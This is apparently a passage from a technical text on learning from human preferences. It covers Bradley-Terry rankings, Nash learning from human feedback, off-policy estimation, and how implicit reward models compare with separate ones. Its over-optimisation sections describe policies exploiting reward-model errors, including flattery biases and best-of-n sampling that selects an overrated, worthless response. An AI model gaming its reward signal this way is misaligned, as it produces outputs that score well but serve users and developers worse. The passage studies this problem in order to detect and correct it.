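With equal numbers of comparisons, X, Y and Z all receive the same Bradley-Terry score, as in the earlier cycle of responses. The scores also depend on which other policies are included. If the developer of Y enters an identical copy, X now has two opponents it usually beats, and Z has two it usually loses to. The average win rates become 51.9% for X, 50% for Y and its copy, and 48.1% for Z, so X ranks first and Z last although none of the policies has changed.

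In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested how well one score per chatbot describes 1.8 million Arena votes. Statistical models that allow cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, predicted held-out votes almost no better than ordinary scores did. Cycles therefore seem to matter little for the average performance of these chatbots, although people could still have cyclic preferences about the answers to a particular prompt.

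Bakshi and colleagues found a clearer problem with closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes without a tie, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Drawing on choice theory, Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently. For two versions of the same model, the gap in log-odds was 1.37 times what the scores implied, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The multiplier falls to 1.19 if ties count as half wins.

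Correcting for these relationships barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know how often users will prefer its new version to the old one. A direct win rate measures this without relying on either version's results against other opponents.

### The von Neumann winner

When win rates form a cycle, no single policy beats all the others, but some mixture of them never loses on average. Suppose that X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 70%, and Z beats X 80%. Y and Z have the highest average win rate, 55%, but X usually beats Y, and Y usually beats Z. Now consider a policy that uses X a third of the time, Y half the time and Z a sixth of the time. Against X, it wins

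(1/3) × 50% + (1/2) × 40% + (1/6) × 80% = 50%.

It also wins exactly 50% of the time against Y and against Z. A *von Neumann winner* is a mixture that no rival beats more than half the time. If one policy beats all the others, that policy alone is the von Neumann winner.

Such a mixture always exists when there are finitely many policies. The proof uses a game in which two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other's, minus one half. One player's gain is the other's loss, and the rules treat both alike. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that each player has a mixture that guarantees an expected payoff of at least zero. If both use such a mixture, neither can gain by changing, so the pair forms a *Nash equilibrium*.

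Comparing policies as a game requires only the probability that people prefer one option to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach as a way to allow for cycles in preferences, which link functions rule out.

The von Neumann winner can still have a low value. When judges make no errors, the winner between the steady and risky policies chooses the steady one every time, no matter how much the risky one sometimes earns. Zhang and Ying raise this as an objection to methods that look for the most preferred policy. Gölz and colleagues' distortion bounds limit how much value is lost, but only when rewards have a known range.

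### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models, which can produce too many responses to list in a table of win rates. It uses a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. This model is still fitted to feedback, but it can represent cyclic preferences because it does not give each response its own score.

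The learned policy π and its opponent π′ then play a game with the payoff

P(π preferred to π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The policy maximizes this payoff and the opponent minimizes it, so both are penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

Training a policy only to beat its latest version may never settle on one policy. Suppose people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The best reply to X is Z, the best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X again. The average of all these policies might still be good, but keeping and running every past version of a large language model would take a lot of storage and compute.

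Nash-MD makes the opponent a geometric mixture of the current policy and the initial one, which multiplies powers of their probabilities instead of averaging them. If the current policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the initial policy gives them 0.5 each, an equal geometric mixture gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Munos and colleagues prove that, with this opponent, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium when each response's probability can be adjusted separately. They also develop versions for neural networks and test them on text summarisation.

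*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies with shared parameters, which are closer to real language models. It studies a simple form of self-play that is equivalent to IPO with new responses. The latest policy converges with high probability, but the analysis also reveals a possible source of instability. The paper's method, Nash Prox, therefore solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving away from the policy found in the previous one. The paper also applies Nash Prox to language models.

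### Judging a new policy from old comparisons

Collecting new votes for every candidate is slow, so a developer may want to evaluate a new policy from comparisons of older policies' responses. This is possible if the older policies sometimes gave the responses that the new one would give. Suppose the records compare responses from an old policy μ with responses from a rival, and H is 1 when the old policy's response won. The new policy π has an estimated win rate against the same rival of

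ŵ = (1/n) Σ [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] H.

The ratio gives more weight to responses that the new policy would give more often. The table shows an example with three responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Win rate against the rival | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The new policy's win rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% = 65%. The weighted average gives this answer with enough data, but it relies heavily on the one record in ten that contains C. With 1,000 old comparisons, its standard error is 6.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,000 new ones. The developer would therefore need about 18 old comparisons to match the information in one new one.

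If the old policy never gave C, the records would show only that the new policy's win rate lies between 9% and 89%. The old policy must therefore give a positive probability to every response that the new one might give, a requirement known as *coverage*. Similarly, the Arena estimator cannot estimate the win rate of a pair of models that the website never shows.

The problem is worse for long texts because the weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the weight for the whole response is about 13,800. If neither of the policies being compared produced the recorded responses, the developer also has to multiply two such weights together.

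One alternative is to train a preference model on the old comparisons and use it to predict how often the new policy would win. This avoids extreme weights, but any error in the predictions carries over to the result. The two approaches can be combined:

ŵ = average predicted win rate of the new policy + average of [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] × (H − predicted H).

The correction uses the recorded votes to measure the preference model's errors, then weights them to match how often the new policy would give each response. If the developer knows the old policy's probabilities and fits the preference model on separate data, the estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are poor. Good predictions make the estimate more precise because the weighted errors are smaller. But the correction cannot detect errors on responses that the old policy never gave.

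### Confidence intervals for differences in value

The same kind of correction works for observed choices. If people are soft-optimal, the logarithm of their choice probabilities gives correct differences in value between policies in the same environment. But an analyst has to estimate those probabilities, and flexible machine-learning methods tend to smooth their predictions, which can bias the estimated difference by more than its standard error.

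*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* develops a *debiased* estimator for this problem. For a policy π₁, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the observed choice probabilities π̂(a|s), and use log π̂(a|s) as the reward.
2. Estimate the action values Q̂(s, a) of π₁ under this reward, and average them over π₁'s actions to get the state values V̂(s).
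3. Average V̂(s₀) over the observed starting states. This is the *plug-in estimate*.
4. Add a correction, averaged over all the recorded steps.

The correction for each step is

ρ(s) × [ω (log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)) + ω − 1], with ω = π₁(a|s) / π̂(a|s).

The factor ρ(s) gives more weight to states that π₁ would visit more often than they occur in the data. The first term in the square brackets compares Q̂ with the reward and next state that followed, so it averages zero if Q̂ is correct. The remaining part, ω − 1, is a check on the classifier's estimated choice probabilities. If they are correct, ω averages 1 in every state. If the classifier underestimates the probability of actions that π₁ takes, those actions appear in the data more often than predicted, and the average rises above 1.

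In the earlier example, a person picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the classifier smooths these to 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, the plug-in estimate of the difference in value between always choosing A and always choosing B is log(0.60/0.27) = 0.80, although the true difference is 1. With a single decision, only the ω − 1 part of the correction remains. With enough data, this part averages 0.665/0.60 − 1 = 0.109 for A and 0.245/0.27 − 1 = −0.094 for B. Adding the gap between these averages, about 0.20, brings the estimate to 1.00.

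The correction leaves an error of about 0.005 in the value of each policy, whereas the error for A was about 0.10 before the correction. The remaining errors happen to cancel almost completely here. They depend on the square of the classifier's error, much as in Kallus's orthogonalised learner.

The confidence intervals are valid when estimation error becomes negligible relative to random sampling error, which shrinks at the rate 1/√n for n recorded histories. The classifier's error enters as a square, so it becomes negligible if the error itself shrinks faster than 1/n^(1/4). Errors in ρ and Q̂ enter as a product, so a good estimate of one can compensate for a slower estimate of the other. The final estimate then behaves like an average of one number per history, and the spread of those numbers gives its standard error. For a difference in value between two policies, the analyst subtracts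 their numbers within each history before measuring the spread.

The analyst also has to fit the models on different histories from those used in the averages, because a model that has memorised the data will seem to need little correction. *Cross-fitting* does this without wasting data. The analyst divides the histories into, say, five groups and evaluates each group with models fitted to the other four.

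Van der Laan and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated decisions with four actions, repeating each experiment 300 times. With 10,000 histories, the plug-in estimate of a fixed policy's value had a bias of 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.048. With a bias that large relative to the standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 60% of the time. The correction reduced the bias to 0.014 and left the standard deviation almost unchanged, and the corrected intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. Their coverage was 94% with 2,500 histories and 91% with 5,000, so the intervals can be slightly too narrow in smaller samples.

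The estimates are less precise when π₁ favours actions that people rarely take. If π₁ always takes an action that people choose 1% of the time, each record of that action has a weight of about 100. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the assumptions behind the pseudo-reward.

Van der Laan and colleagues applied the method to 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated the effect of preventing everyone from seeing a doctor during the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.95, they estimated that this restriction would reduce the discounted number of visits by 0.225 per episode (95% interval 0.197 to 0.253) and raise the value by 0.379 (95% interval 0.285 to 0.473). Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.99 gave similar results.

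The rise in value does not show that the restriction would make people better off because, as in the restaurant example, this value leaves out what people gain from having a choice, such as being able to see a doctor on a day when they feel unusually ill. Under the economists' version of the choice model, removing an option cannot increase a person's expected welfare once that benefit is included.

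## Over-optimisation, inspection and reuse

Win rates only show how the policies being compared perform. A reward model can score responses that nobody has compared. Developers can check its scores for mistakes before using them to train a policy, and can use the same reward model to judge the responses of later models. But some of the scores will be wrong, and a policy trained to earn high scores tends to produce responses whose scores are too high.

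### When the score rises and quality falls

*Over-optimisation* means that further optimisation raises the learned score while true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the values of a model's ordinary responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One response in 1,000 is worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 2. The developer uses *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

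| Responses generated | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Among 30 responses, the overrated one rarely appears. Among 1,000, it appears 63% of the time and always wins.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

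Quality first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the following curves fit the large model's scores:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty strength. Quality falls back to its initial level at twice the distance of its peak under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

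Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising divergence from the initial policy had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not measurably improve the quality reached at a given divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.

Simple random errors cannot explain the fall in quality. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the rare but large one in the example.

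### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct methods have no separate score to over-optimise, but their policies can still get worse as they move away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a similar method that stops pushing two responses apart once their implicit rewards differ by a set margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

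For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well.

Skipping the reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation. These experiments tested only direct methods, so they do not show whether over-optimisation is worse with or without a reward model.

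The proposed cause is the coverage gap described earlier, which lets a policy fit the comparisons while favouring responses that nobody has compared. The researchers reproduced the effect with a small network that chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods made both sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to some that were not in the data.

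The implicit reward is little help in detecting the decline. Among models of the same size, its accuracy in predicting preferences had no clear relation to the win rate. To decide when to stop training, a developer still needs someone to judge the policy's responses.

### Low error and a poor policy

The reward model in the best-of-n example scores 99.9% of responses correctly and ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so it would do extremely well on an ordinary test. But a policy that always maximises the model's score gives only the worthless response.

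This is possible because test error is an average over the test responses, and optimisation changes which responses the policy gives. An error on one response in 1,000 hardly affects the test, but it affects every output once the policy gives only that response. A penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The best penalised policy gives the worthless response 0.4% of the time with β = 1, 43% with β = 0.2 and 99.5% with β = 0.1.

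A similar failure can occur when limited data is the only source of error. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the fitted reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate, provided the measure of error gives less weight to errors the data could hardly reveal. But in some cases a policy that maximises the fitted reward still fails where a more cautious method would succeed with the same data.

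Suppose one response beats a standard answer in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Another 100 responses are only as good as the standard answer, and people compare each of them with it three times. About 12 of these will win all three comparisons by luck. A developer who picks the response with the highest win rate will choose one of those 12 instead of the first response.

The cautious alternative is *pessimism*, which ranks options by the low end of their plausible values. The 95% confidence interval for the well-tested response runs from 57% to 63%, while the interval for a response with three wins out of three runs from 29% to 100%, so pessimism picks the well-tested response. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same idea to whole policies, choosing the one with the best worst-case reward across the rewards that are plausible given the data.

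The guarantees for pessimism do not easily extend to large reward models. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that the guarantees require the possible rewards to lie within fixed bounds, which may not hold for a neural network.

A pessimistic score is deliberately lower than the best estimate of the true reward, yet it can lead to a better policy. Avoiding over-optimisation therefore requires a score that does not overrate the responses the policy can reach, but that score need not match the true reward. For best-of-n sampling, the score only needs to rank the sampled responses correctly.

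### Testing a reward model before training a policy

With the two-stage method, developers can test the reward model before any policy learns from it. They can write two versions of an answer, one with added flattery, and compare their scores. If the flattering version scores higher, they can correct the reward model before training the policy.

A large reward model is no easier to read than any other neural network, so inspecting one means testing it on individual cases. These tests can easily miss rare errors. In the best-of-n example, a random sample of 100 responses would miss the overrated response 90% of the time. Checking the highest-scoring responses among many thousands would reveal it almost at once.

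*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) has each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. This exhaustive search is possible only because the replies are so short, and a model may treat single words differently from full answers.

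*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same method to study where such differences come from. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically in the values they favoured from those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from the two base models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A reward model's scores therefore reflect both the feedback and the language model it started from.

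Other biases may come from the feedback itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counted how often superficial features appeared in the preferred and rejected responses of 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train four reward models. The features were unevenly distributed between the two, so the models could have learned to treat them as signs of quality. The study then checked whether the models relied on these features more than people did.

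An audit can also help to repair a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, checked them against altered responses, and identified six features that a policy might exploit. To correct such a bias, it used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response without changing its substance, then trained the reward model to keep rejecting that response. This improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. These tests evaluate only the reward model, so they do not show how much a policy trained on it would improve.

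None of these audits requires knowing the true reward. They are most useful when the score is wrong, although someone still has to judge which response is better. Treating the score as evidence of what people value is riskier, because part of the score may come from the base model.

### Inspecting an implicit reward

Developers can also inspect the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* constructed implicit rewards from the differences between the log probabilities of Llama and Gemma, and found the same biases in them as in the separate reward models.

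The main disadvantage of inspecting an implicit reward is that the reward exists only once the policy does. Inspection therefore cannot prevent a mistake in training, though it may reveal one before release. By then, developers can also read the policy's responses, which are more direct evidence of how it behaves.

Implicit rewards also depend heavily on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Someone inspecting the implicit reward with the paraphrases would have concluded that the policy preferred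 disagreement.

### Scoring new responses

A developer who keeps a reward model can use it to pick the best of several new responses or to label new pairs for training. This works only if the scores remain accurate on responses unlike those in the original comparisons.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with separate reward models, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out data from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out data, the two did about equally well, and the separate reward model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

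They also used each kind of reward to label a policy's new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. An implicit reward can therefore be reused, but in this experiment it helped much less than a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues found a more mixed pattern with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked two responses correctly.

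| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

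The separate reward model did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did about as well or better. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit reward generalised so much better from chat to mathematics and code.

### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each reward is computed. A separate reward model turns the whole response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the score from that. If the model learns to score one response higher, the scores of responses with similar representations also rise. Language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, so paraphrases of that response tend to score higher too.

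An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular words, which must sum to 1. Suppose a policy answers "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%. People prefer "Yes" to "No", and training raises "Yes" to 69.7% and lowers "No" to 4.7%. "Sure" falls to 19.2% and "Nope" to 6.4%. Both shrink by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal, and the model has learned nothing from the comparison about whether "Sure" is better than "Nope".

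Razin and colleagues prove that this happens for any one-word responses that are missing from the training data, if training does not change the representations. The implicit reward then ranks these responses no better than chance, while a separate reward model can rank them correctly if the responses' representations are suitable. With longer responses, training can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response, which fits the 2% result.

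This could explain why the separate reward model predicted human comparisons best in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments. They had proposed that judging a response is simpler than producing one. Razin and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of producing responses makes implicit rewards less accurate. Their task used routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, although the policy that defined it produced no correct routes.

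A policy can rank answers correctly but rarely produce the correct one because its implicit reward depends on the ratio of each answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to seven in a billion and leaves the wrong answers almost unchanged, the implicit reward ranks the answers correctly, but the policy will almost never give the correct one. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing responses may still explain why DPO's policies are worse. Their experiment concerns only the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward.

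### Filtering data and training later policies

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. Keeping the best of several responses to the same prompt only requires the model to rank them correctly. But using a single cut-off score for all prompts could discard good answers to one question and keep poor answers to another, because scores fitted to comparisons within each prompt are not comparable across prompts.

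Training a new policy by reinforcement learning also takes more than a correct ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the scores must differ enough among the responses the policy is likely to give. Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never produces. The ranking is perfect, but the policy gets almost no signal about which of its own responses to favour.

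The variance of the scores across the policy's responses measures this signal. The time needed to improve by a given amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger.

One experiment used an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A reward function that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Early in training, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. This advantage may not last, because longer training on a learned score can lead to over-optimisation.

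The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a reward model that trains one policy well may train another slowly. When the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict results in best-of-n sampling, but that success in reinforcement learning also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training. A developer reusing a reward model for reinforcement learning therefore has to test it with the new policy, even if the environment has not changed.
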